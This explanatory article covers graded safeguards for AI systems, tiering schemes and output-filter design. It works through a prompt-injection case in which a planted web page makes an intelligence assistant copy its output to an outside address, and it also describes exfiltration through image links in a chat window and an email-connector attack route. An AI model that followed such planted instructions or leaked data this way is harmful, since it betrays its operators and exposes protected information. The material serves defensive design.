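# Graded safeguards for AI systems: output filters, monitoring, human approval and audits

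## What graded safeguards are

Graded safeguards are measures to limit the harm an AI system could do. The more harm a system could do, the more safeguards it has and the stricter they are. A company with a simple chatbot may do no more than check the chatbot's replies before customers read them. A ministry whose AI system works on state secrets may also record what the system does, require a named person to approve certain steps, and bring in inspectors periodically to check whether the other measures work. Governments, security agencies and software companies recommend versions of this approach but differ a good deal on the details.

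Two invented systems sit near opposite ends of the range. A shop's website has a chatbot that uses the shop's public pages to answer questions about opening hours, delivery prices and the returns policy. It has no access to orders or accounts and can only reply in the chat window. An intelligence office has an assistant that searches classified reports, which a government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. The assistant drafts assessments from what it finds and can send them to other offices.

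Both are AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as a chat interface, for practical use. When considering safety, it helps to include the data, tools and people around the model too. The shop and the intelligence office could license the same model, and the assistant would still be more dangerous, almost entirely because of the reports it can open and the messages it can send.

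The assistant is also an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools. A language model cannot search a database by itself, so it writes a short text that names a tool and the inputs for it (search, "port", since March). The surrounding software runs the search and returns the results to the model as text. Each such request is a tool call, and at each one the software can make a record, refuse, or wait for a person. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers systems whose actions cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", as the assistant's do when it sends something. It mostly leaves aside chatbots and systems that look things up without acting on their own, so its distinction fits the two examples well.

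### A question for the shop's chatbot

Suppose a customer asks whether they can return a coat after forty days. The software finds the returns page, sends it to the model with the question, and gets back a draft reply.

An output filter is an automatic check that can block, edit or replace a model's draft before the customer receives it. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes the simplest kind, which compares the text with a list of banned words and patterns. More elaborate filters use a second model trained to recognise abuse or dangerous instructions. Both kinds usually have access only to the current exchange. If the draft contains an insult, or a string of digits that looks like a card number, the customer gets a stock apology instead.

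Many chatbots display a reply word by word as the model produces it, which they can't do if a filter has to check the whole reply first. FINOS describes a compromise in which the software displays the words immediately and withdraws them if a check fails partway through, so the customer can briefly read text that is then removed.

Monitoring means recording what a system does and examining the record, live or later, so that someone can respond. The shop might keep its chat logs and have an employee read fifty of them every Friday. One Friday she finds that the chatbot has been telling customers they can return items after forty days, although the policy allows only thirty. The filter passed those replies because a reply with the wrong number of days looks much like a correct one. She can have the fault corrected, and the shop can honour the promises, but customers have already read the replies.

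Human approval requires the system to wait until a named person permits a particular action, release or deployment. An approver could read every reply after it passes the filter and before the customer sees it, but the shop would then need staff for every conversation, as a help desk does. Bengio and colleagues give chat applications with millions of users as a case where decisions come too quickly for a person to approve each one. The shop can instead have a manager approve the chatbot before it goes live and again whenever somebody changes it.

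An audit is a periodic examination, by someone other than the operators, of whether the safeguards exist and work. The shop's auditor might come once a year to check whether the filter is still on after the last software update, how it handles twenty test messages, and whether anyone has actually been reading the logs on Fridays. She might do all this without looking at the coat question.

### A request to the classified assistant

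An analyst asks the assistant to summarise everything since March on a foreign port and send the result to the regional desk. The model produces a search call, and the software returns twelve reports. One of them quotes an entire web page, which contains an instruction for any AI processing the page to send a copy of its work to another address as well.

That sentence is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material a model reads and meant to make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. NIST calls this "indirect prompt injection". Microsoft, in its security guidance for AI applications, uses "prompt injection" more broadly to include hostile commands a user types directly. When the user is trying to get around the safeguards, the more common term is "jailbreaking".

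Suppose the injection succeeds. The model drafts a sound assessment, then produces a send call addressed to both the regional desk and the stranger. The output filter checks the draft and finds nothing wrong. A filter that inspects only the prose will miss the extra recipient.

The approver has more information. The software holds the send call and shows a named officer the draft, the recipients and the list of source reports. She can remove the second address or refuse the whole message. The searches and the drafting can proceed without her approval. Microsoft advises operators to decide in advance which actions are critical, such as external data transfers and the processing of confidential information.

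Monitoring covers activity over a longer period than this one message. The log records every search term, opened report, draft and recipient for all the analysts. A rule might raise an alarm whenever a send call includes an address that the office has never written to. If the alarm also blocks the call, the assessment is not sent. If the alarm only goes to a duty officer's queue and he reads it after lunch, a stranger has had the assessment all morning. The office can then only cut off the assistant's access and find out what else was sent the same way.

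Months later, an auditor draws a sample of the assessments the assistant has sent. She checks that each was approved by someone entitled to approve it, that the log has no gaps, and that the alarm still sounds when she sends a test message to an unknown address. She cannot take back messages that have already gone out, but she may discover that one officer approved two hundred in an afternoon, and the office can then change how it handles later ones.

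Least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires, is a simpler measure that would have stopped the second copy before any of these people had work to do. If the send tool accepts only a fixed list of offices, it rejects the stranger's address no matter what the model produces. Microsoft gives the example of an IT support agent that can read a single knowledge base, cannot write to it, and can connect only to approved addresses. Limited access is also the main reason the shop's chatbot is harmless. A prompt injection on a public page might make it rude, but it has no send tool. Least privilege is a choice about how to build the system, and it determines how much work is left for the filter, the monitor, the approver and the auditor.

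### Before and after the harm

*Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rules on internal checks for federal managers from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), divides controls by timing into preventive and detective ones. A preventive control is meant to stop an unwanted event from occurring, and a detective control is meant to discover one afterwards and correct it in good time. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first and to use both kinds where the risk calls for it. If they cannot put a preventive control in place, GAO tells them to strengthen the detective controls and speed them up.

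Output filters and human approval are preventive controls. Monitoring is mostly detective, though it can prevent harm if an alarm halts a tool call. If the alarm sits in an unread queue, it only records the harm. According to GAO, the effectiveness of any detective control depends on how quickly someone acts on it. The response is therefore as much a part of a monitoring safeguard as the log.

Auditors examine the other safeguards (the filter, the log and the human approver) and assess the AI system only through them. Singapore's government recommends such audits in its guidance on AI agents. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, in *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, summarises the guidance as saying that organisations should regularly audit human oversight to check that it stays effective.

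GAO also asks managers to divide key duties among different people, so that no one person authorises, processes, records and reviews the same transaction. In the intelligence office, the analyst who asked for the assessment would not approve its dispatch, and whoever maintains the log would not audit it.

### Misses and false alarms

Each of these safeguards sorts cases into those to stop and those to let pass, and it can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a harmful case that gets through, such as the chatbot's forty-day promise, which the filter didn't stop. A false alarm is a harmless case that the safeguard blocks or flags. Blocking a reply about kitchen knives because "knife" is on the filter's list would be a false alarm.

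A made-up example shows why misses and false alarms should be counted separately. Suppose the chatbot writes 1,000 replies, 10 of them harmful, and the filter blocks 8 of the harmful replies and 20 of the 990 harmless ones. Its miss rate is 20 per cent and its false-alarm rate is about 2 per cent, but 20 of the 28 replies it blocks are harmless. Because harmful replies are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct blocks.

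A false alarm can also do more harm at the intelligence office than at the shop. The shop only has to apologize to a customer who wanted a bread knife, but an approver at the intelligence office who refuses a proper message could delay a warning to the regional desk by a day.

### The scale in its simplest form

Each step up in possible harm requires all the safeguards from the step below, plus more. In the middle rows of this table, the shop's chatbot has some powers it doesn't have in the original example.

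| What the system can do | Example | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from public material | The shop's chatbot | Output filter |
| Read private data | The chatbot, if it could look up a customer's orders | Output filter, monitoring |
| Take actions that are hard to undo | The chatbot, if it could also issue refunds | Output filter, monitoring, human approval of large refunds |
| Handle secrets, or do grave damage | The intelligence office's assistant | Output filter, monitoring, human approval, regular audits |

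This table is a rule of thumb that appears, in whole or in part, in many documents, though no authority has issued it. GAO tells federal managers, without reference to AI, that higher risks need stronger controls. The UK government applied the same principle to whole AI organisations in its 2023 paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, writing that it did not expect organisations working at lower risk to consider the full range of measures. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies recommend continuous monitoring, strict control of privileges and human approval for high-impact actions.

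These bodies use different criteria for grading. GAO looks at how likely an unwanted event is and how much damage it would do. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, starts from an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and asks organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval. The law firm CMS, in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, reads the same framework as tying human involvement to the complexity of the task. Complexity is a separate criterion, because even a very simple task, such as sending a classified file, can do serious damage if the file goes to the wrong address. The companies that build the models have their own tier schemes, and the twelve that Bengio and colleagues tabulate differ in their levels and in what each level requires.

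Some guidance hardly grades safeguards at all. Microsoft labels content filtering, least privilege, human approval of critical actions and monitoring all as "must have", and its worked example for filtering is a customer-service chatbot. Microsoft does grade within individual controls, though. For example, it suggests that people review only high-impact decisions or outputs in which the system has low confidence.

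The documents also don't share a vocabulary. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 separate measures from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025, and found the field fragmented and its terms inconsistent. One of their examples is "red teaming", which broadly means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Frameworks use the term for different activities by different people, so two organisations that both report red teaming may have done quite different things.

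## What puts a system in a higher tier

The shop's chatbot and the intelligence office's assistant are easy to place because they differ in nearly every respect that matters. Most systems are more mixed, and their tier depends on which properties an organisation sorts by. Published schemes use six properties: how sensitive the data is, what people do with the output, what the system can do on its own, whether anyone can undo its actions, who can reach the system, and how capable the underlying model is. Each scheme uses only a few, so the same system can be in the top tier of one scheme and the bottom tier of another.

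### Sensitivity of the data

US federal agencies sort their computer systems by the information in them, using NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. For each type of information, an agency estimates how much harm would follow if the wrong people saw it (a loss of confidentiality), if somebody improperly changed or destroyed it (integrity), and if the right people couldn't use it (availability).

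Each estimate is low, moderate or high. Low means limited harm, such as a minor financial loss or a department that still does its main job, but noticeably worse. Moderate means serious harm, such as a significant financial loss or injuries that don't threaten life. High means severe or catastrophic harm, where the organisation can no longer perform one of its primary functions or people could die.

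A system usually holds several types of information. On each of the three estimates it takes the highest rating among them, which NIST calls the high water mark. To choose safeguards, agencies then treat the highest of the system's three ratings as its overall level. A reasonable manager might rate the chatbot and the assistant like this:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
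|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: public pages | Not applicable | Low | Low |
| Shop: chat logs | Low | Low | Low |
| Shop's chatbot as a whole | Low | Low | Low |
| Office: classified reports | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Office: list of approved recipients | Low | High | Low |
| Office's assistant as a whole | High | High | Moderate |

The chatbot rates low overall and the assistant rates high. The list of recipients is an ordinary file, but it rates high for integrity because anyone who could add an address to it could have secrets sent there. The assistant's rating only illustrates the calculation, since NIST excludes classified information from FIPS 199 and governments protect it under separate rules.

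Another manager could rate the same systems differently. In one of NIST's examples, an organisation with public information on a web server rates both integrity and availability as moderate. The shop's chat logs would also get a higher rating if customers typed in card numbers, or said they were returning a coat because of an illness. The shop keeps those logs to monitor the chatbot, so a safeguard can raise the rating of the system it protects.

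The high water mark rule is cautious, since a single secret file puts a system with a million public pages in the top tier. Managers therefore have a reason to store the file elsewhere, which may well be cheaper than protecting the whole system to the standard the file needs.

FIPS 199 also has agencies rate a system's information but not the programs that process it, a gap that matters more for AI agents than for the databases of 2004. NIST acknowledged in a footnote that running programs need protection too, but assumed for simplicity that the information would indicate the worst case. An agent's worst case may have little to do with its files. If the shop lets its chatbot issue refunds, the possible loss grows even though the files may stay much the same. Managers can correct for this by adjusting the rating, as in NIST's example of a power plant whose managers raised the system's confidentiality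 rating from low to moderate because they thought the calculated rating was unrealistic.

Each overall level (low, moderate or high) has a baseline, which is a standard list of controls. NIST is now writing overlays, which adapt those lists to AI. In January, NIST (2026) outlined the first overlay, for AI that makes predictions. Its candidate controls include least privilege, event logging, continuous monitoring and output filtering. NIST plans later volumes for generative AI, developers and agents. The overlays differ more by kind of AI than by stakes, because NIST assumes that every system starts from the moderate level. It has asked reviewers whether that assumption is sensible.

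NIST planned to publish the first drafts for public comment by the middle of 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. In October 2026, the January outline was still the latest draft on the project's page, titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The title follows a September executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

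### Use of the output

One of the two examples in the January outline is a system that scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening. Its use puts it above the moderate tier, because a wrong prediction can keep a candidate from getting a job. If only its data counted, moderate would seem about right, since résumés aren't very sensitive.

The White House budget office (OMB) sorts federal AI in this second way. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as memorandum M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on civil liberties, access to jobs, housing and credit, health, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets such as classified information.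 Fifteen kinds of use are presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, robots that could injure people, and hiring. An agency that thinks the presumption is wrong in a particular case must explain why in writing to its chief AI officer.

An agency that uses high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices. It must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone outside the development team reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. After deployment, the agency monitors the system, trains its operators and provides human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision get a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and users and the public can send feedback. These practices include most of the safeguards from the simple scale (monitoring, human oversight and an independent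 check) but not an output filter.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the AI. A chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously hinder critical operations, and small, short pilots are exempt. The memorandum sets no equivalent minimum for other federal AI, though ordinary security and privacy rules still apply. It does not cover national security systems, so it would not govern the intelligence office's assistant.

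GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the government's inventory at 3,611 uses, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of these. One is a voice bot for its call centres, which is fairly similar to the shop's chatbot but is in the top tier because of what callers need from it.

Another 110 uses were on the presumed list, but agencies judged them not to be high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, many agencies argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks it would be much easier to determine whether the AI is part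 of the decision-making process at all. Her test is clearer, but it would cover many uses, including a tool that only fetches an applicant's file.

The dispute sharpened in August 2026 over hiring. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, gave the view of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office. Kupor argues that if an official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on it, the official's judgement justifies the decision and the AI's output generally does not. On this view, an AI system can screen résumés and summarise candidates without being high-impact. Kupor adds that the use is high-impact if officials in practice just ratify what the AI produced, whatever the formal review procedure.

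Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still escape the minimum practices. The objection seems largely right, because the test is circular. Whether the tool is high-impact depends on whether officials really read the applications. An official with 400 applications and four hours has 36 seconds for each, and someone would have to monitor the process to find out whether the official reads them. But an agency may skip monitoring once it has decided that the tool is not high-impact. Kupor does require agencies to keep the official's own conclusion on file and to check the AI's accuracy by sampling, which helps if they do it.

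The European Union's AI Act also sorts AI systems by use. It bans some practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires some others to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most of the rest alone. Stand-alone systems can be high-risk if they are used in listed fields such as employment, education, migration, biometrics and access to essential services. AI can also be high-risk if it is part of a product already covered by safety law, such as a medical device or machinery.

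Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, and build in automatic logging and a way for people to oversee the system. The system must also meet accuracy and security standards, and providers must check that it complies with the rules before selling it. Organisations that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it.

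None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas. National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect in July 2026, days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun. The amendment also added AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, to the banned tier. That ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

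The Act raises a problem similar to the "principal basis" one, because a system in a listed field can stay out of the high-risk tier if it does not materially influence decisions. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* describes as arriving alongside the amendment. The shop's chatbot is clearly not high-risk, so the shop mainly has to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI system. The intelligence office's assistant is outside the Act, which does not cover systems used only for national security.

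### Power to act, reversibility and reach

An agent can turn a mistake into a payment or a deleted file, and may repeat it many times before anyone checks, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until a person believes it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts agents by what happens if they fail. Its critical tier is for irreversible harm, as in healthcare or critical infrastructure. The lower tiers are, in descending order, for significant but recoverable harm (deploying code, managing financial accounts), limited harm (scheduling, research assistance), and output that people can easily verify, such as a draft that someone will read.

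These tiers come from a survey and rest on judgement, and nobody has tested whether they predict harm. They also mix consequences with fields of work. For example, an agent that books meeting rooms in a hospital works in healthcare, but a wrong booking takes only a minute to fix.

Reversibility should still be a separate criterion, because it determines whether a control that detects harm after it happens is enough. A log that an employee reads may be enough for refunds that the shop can cancel, but not for disclosed secrets that the intelligence office can't recover. This is the main reason to require human approval for irreversible actions and rely on monitoring for many of the others.

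An organisation can sometimes move an action down a tier by making it more reversible. For example, a mail system that holds every outgoing message for ten minutes gives a monitor time to stop a bad one, without any change to the model or its data.

Reach mostly affects how likely harm is, while the data and the power to act determine how bad it could be. People can reach an AI system by typing into it or by writing something it will later read. Anyone on the internet can type into the shop's chatbot. Only cleared analysts can type into the assistant, but whoever wrote that web page in the port report also reached it. Syed and colleagues cite a test of 1,054 cases in which hidden instructions of this kind succeeded about one time in four against an agent built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. A scheme that counts only authorised users would therefore understate the assistant's reach.

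NIST keeps likelihood out of the FIPS 199 rating and tells agencies to consider threats and weaknesses separately. A good argument for this is that estimates of likelihood are unreliable, and an office that trusts its analysts could convince itself that a system full of secrets belongs in a low tier.

### Capability of the model

The companies that build the most advanced models sort them by what they can do. They can't sort by data or use in the same way, because they don't know what each customer will connect a model to. They test, for example, how much a model helps people make a biological weapon compared with an ordinary internet search. If the result crosses a threshold, they apply stronger safeguards, and a strict policy would require them to pause development or release until those safeguards are ready.

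Three companies' 2025 policies illustrate such tiers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a "High" threshold for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and required sufficient safeguards before their release. Models that could open entirely new routes would be "Critical" and would also need safeguards during development. Anthropic used numbered AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 it applied the third level to a model for the first time, with tighter security against model theft and measures against the model's use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" and tied security and deployment measures to them. Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 versions are not a reliable guide to the three companies' current commitments.

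*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A policy combining the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores are not only the result of an impossible standard.

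Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept. This is the most relevant result for knowing when a model changes tier. Thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that have no measurable definition, and most companies write that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

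Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. The grading also involved judgement, and the standard came from an earlier proposal that their organisation, SaferAI, was closely involved in. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But vague wording matters more now that laws refer to these policies. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives developers a reason to word their frameworks vaguely.

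Sorting systems by capability has a deeper weakness. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts in Oxford, points out that tests show only the least a model can do, since someone may later get more out of it. Models also have uneven abilities, so a test can miss a dangerous strength in an otherwise mediocre model. A capability only becomes a threat when someone has the means and the wish to use it. The group, which included several of the people behind the SaferAI evaluation, would rather define tiers by expected harm, which combines how likely each outcome is with how bad it would be.

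The simplest way to calculate expected harm is to multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. A 1 per cent chance of losing £1 million and a 50 per cent chance of losing £20,000 both come to £10,000. The method works where there are records to estimate from, and Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a promising case. For a harm that has never happened, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and the expected harm would be wrong by the same factor. The memo suggests describing scenarios instead and, if that fails too, returning to capability.

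If the chatbot and the assistant run on the same model, their capability is the same, so it can't be used to put them in different tiers. Considering capability does identify a risk in the chatbot that the other properties miss. If the model could help someone make a weapon, a customer with a good jailbreak could get that help through the returns chatbot on the shop's public web page. The shop can't test for this and has to depend on the model company's safeguards.

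### Four hard cases

Suppose the shop gives its chatbot a tool that issues refunds. This power to act is the only property that moves the chatbot to a higher tier, since the model is the same, the data has barely changed, and refunds for coats are not on the European or American lists of high-stakes uses. How far it moves depends on the tool. Store credit of up to £40 is a small risk, because the shop can cancel it when someone notices an error. Bank transfers of any amount are a much larger risk and would justify the human approval that the simple scale requires.

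The chatbot could also become dangerous without any new tool. Among many thousands of customers, a few will be in crisis, and one may tell the chatbot that they want to die. Nearly every scheme would leave the chatbot in the lowest tier because it holds no secrets, takes no actions and leaves the decision that matters to the customer, whereas the presumptions in M-25-21 concern decisions by agencies. Syed and colleagues write that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement. That is true for a customer asking about a returns policy, but much less true for someone in crisis who is alone and may act immediately.

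The problem arose because the shop rated only the intended use. Vought lists use outside the intended context as a source of risk, but an organisation can rate such uses only once it knows about them, usually from its logs. A sensible response for the shop is probably to keep the system in its current tier and add a filter that recognises such messages and replies with emergency contacts. But the owner of a companion app whose users regularly confide in it should expect people in crisis and rate the app accordingly from the start.

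A system that can read secret files but cannot act shows the opposite pattern. Without its send tool, the assistant can only search reports and show summaries to the analyst who asked. It is still in the top tier for data but in the lowest for power to act. A prompt injection can no longer make it send anything, but the assistant might show an analyst a report she isn't cleared to see, or leave a crucial warning out of a summary. Access limits, logs and audits address the first problem, and checking summaries against their sources addresses the second. Giving the top tier every safeguard is wasteful here, because an officer who approves outgoing messages would have nothing to do.

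The office should also check that the system can't act, even through software that nobody would list as a tool, such as the chat window. If the window automatically loads images from the web, a model can put words from a report into an image's address, and the window will send them out when it fetches the image.

In the last case, a system's tier changes when someone adds one connector, a piece of software that links it to another service. An office manager has an AI system that reads her company's internal files and can browse the web by opening links from a fixed list. She then connects it to her email so that it can answer routine messages. She might rate the files moderate, the web pages low and the email moderate, and the high water mark would still be moderate.

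That rating is too low. A stranger can now email the system an instruction, and the system can look up the answer in the internal files and email it back. Each part was tolerable without the others. A rule that takes the highest of several separate ratings doesn't account for dangers that come from combining the parts, so somebody has to trace what an outsider could make the whole system do. The manager added the connector in about two minutes, but if the company reviews its tiers each January, the wrong tier could remain in place for most of a year.

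### Rating the system or rating each action

An organisation can also assign a tier to each action instead of to the whole system. The intelligence office's assistant would then search and draft freely, send to approved offices with an entry in the log, and wait for an officer's approval before sending anywhere new. Singapore's checkpoints for human approval and Microsoft's critical actions follow this pattern. M-25-21 falls between the two approaches, because its requirements apply to the AI function and not to the entire information system around it. For example, an agency's benefits website could have a high-impact eligibility checker and an ordinary search box on the same page.

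Rating by action reduces the number of requests approvers must review. If the assistant makes 300 tool calls a day and six of them would send something to a new address, an officer can review those six properly, which she could not do for all 300. Rating by action also lets an organisation add a useful low-risk tool to a high-tier system without having to re-approve everything the system does.

A limit on each action can miss harm that builds up from many actions below it. If a shop's chatbot may issue refunds of up to £40 without approval, and a trick for getting one spreads on a forum, 500 people can collect £20,000 without any request reaching a manager. A cap on total daily refunds would catch that. A cap is harder to set for reading, where a few hundred permitted searches might together reveal something that no single report contains.

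Some tools don't fit a single label. A tool that lets an agent run any command on a computer can list the files in a folder or delete the folder, and software has to interpret the command to determine which it will do. It is safer to rate the whole system by the worst action the tool allows, or to replace the tool with several narrow ones that are easier to rate.

It makes sense to assign tiers to both systems and actions. The system's tier can determine the permanent safeguards, such as access limits, logging and how often audits happen, while the action's tier can determine when a person has to step in. This conclusion is based on how the two methods work, and a trial comparing them could still overturn it. For example, approvers might become careless because the software has already sorted the requests for them.

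### Who assigns the tier, and when

In nearly all of these schemes, the organisation that must pay for the safeguards also decides how many it needs. Federal agencies rate their own information and AI. Under the EU's Act, the company that provides an AI system is the first to judge whether the system is high-risk. Caputo and colleagues say that who sets the levels for advanced models is an important political question, and that, without regulation, companies have been left to decide it.

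Agencies rate their own systems because the people who run a system know best what it connects to, and an outside body could hardly rate several thousand federal uses one by one. But agencies also have an interest in how their systems are rated. FedScoop reports that several agencies altered their inventories around the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices, in some cases removing the high-impact label. Some of those labels may have been mistakes. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, maintains that agencies had been too cautious, particularly about hiring tools. An outsider can't easily tell whether an agency removed a label to correct a mistake or because it was convenient, which is a reason to require the explanation in public.

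Vought provides some check on ratings that are too low. Agencies must publish a summary of each determination and waiver, and a chief AI officer can at any time overrule a colleague who has kept a system out of the high-impact category. But that officer works for the same agency and must promote AI there as well as supervise it. An auditor with no stake in adoption would be more useful for checking low ratings than high ones, since an organisation that rates a system too high mostly harms its own budget.

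Caputo and colleagues recommend rating an advanced model at set points from before training until after release. M-25-21 requires agencies to plan reassessments both periodically and after a "significant modification", a change to the AI or its context that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Reassessing after modifications is more useful for agents, whose powers can change in an afternoon. However, it only works if the person making the change recognises it as significant, and the office manager who added the email connector probably saw it only as a way to save typing. Her company could avoid relying on her judgement by having the software refuse any new connector until someone has rated the system again with the connector included.

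## Output filtering

For a system in the lowest tier, such as the shop's chatbot, an output filter is often the only safeguard that acts on every reply. Filters differ in how they evaluate a draft, the score that triggers a block, and what the customer gets instead of the blocked text.

### How a filter judges a draft

Matching a draft against a list of banned words and patterns takes almost no computing, and anyone can read the list to see why the filter blocked something. But a list produces false alarms like the one about kitchen knives, and a threat that matches nothing on the list gets through.

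A trained classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers collect texts that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, and adjust the classifier until its scores match the labels. Finding enough harmful examples is difficult because few companies have, for instance, thousands of real conversations about chemical weapons.

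Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a language model to write the training examples for their filters. Their team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to allow and what to block. The list allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for instance, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then generated questions and answers of both kinds, which the team translated and paraphrased to produce more examples. If a new danger appears, the team can edit the list and generate a new set.

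An operator can also use a second language model as a judge, which checks the draft against written rules. The judge needs no training, and the shop could change its rules by editing a paragraph. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers with three versions of such a judge. The classifiers blocked more jailbreak attempts, added fewer refusals on ordinary traffic and cost less to run, partly because the team built them on a smaller model. That result comes from one narrow field with plenty of generated training data. A shop that only wants its chatbot to avoid politics might still prefer a judge.

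### Checking a reply before it is finished

If a chatbot displays its reply as the model produces it, the filter has to judge unfinished text. *SentGuard* (2026) compares schedules for checking the reply. Checking after every token (a word or piece of a word) can catch harm soonest, but it requires many checks and often scores half a sentence. Checking only the complete reply gives the filter all the context, but by then the model has finished. The paper's own filter checks each sentence while the model is writing the next, and the customer sees only the sentences that have passed. The text arrives slightly late, but the software never has to withdraw words the customer has already read.

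Sharma and colleagues built an output classifier that runs at every token. It uses the tokens so far to estimate the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the software stops the reply if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

Such a classifier is hard to train because harmful and harmless replies often begin the same way and the labels apply only to whole replies. If half the replies with a certain opening turn out harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5, even if the opening itself is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method from the same company that gives most weight to the points in a reply where the score is highest. The classifier can then give a harmless opening a low score without penalty, but it is penalised heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply.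 The method also averages the scores over 16 tokens during training, so a single odd word is less likely to stop a reply.

Other researchers have labelled the fragments themselves. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) presents 29,000 prompt-reply pairs with a label on each token. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead trains a filter to forecast where a reply is heading, which makes those labels unnecessary. Its filter had an F1 score of 88.2 out of 100 on users' prompts and 81.9 on streamed replies. F1 is high only if a filter catches most harmful text and most of what it flags is harmful. The two tests used different texts, so the difficulty of judging fragments may not explain the whole gap.

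The software around a filter can also fail. When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack an early version, the classifier correctly flagged one person's text, but a bug in the surrounding software kept sending the reply for up to 128 more tokens. This made it look as if the person had found a method that worked on every question.

### Where to set the threshold

An output filter blocks a chat when its score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. Suppose a chatbot has a million chats a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter misses 5 per cent of the harmful chats and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day it blocks 95 harmful chats and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one block in 54 is correct.

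The operator can lower the threshold to catch more harmful chats, or raise it to disturb fewer customers. The top and bottom rows here are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful chats stopped | Harmless chats stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 0.05% | 80 | 500 |
| Middle | 5% | 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 |
| Low | 1% | 5% | 99 | 50,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle stops 15 more harmful chats and 4,500 more harmless ones, or 300 false alarms for each additional harmful chat stopped. Lowering it from middle to low produces 11,250 false alarms for each additional harmful chat stopped. That would be far too many if the harmful chats contain insults, but it could be worth accepting if they contain workable instructions for a biological weapon.

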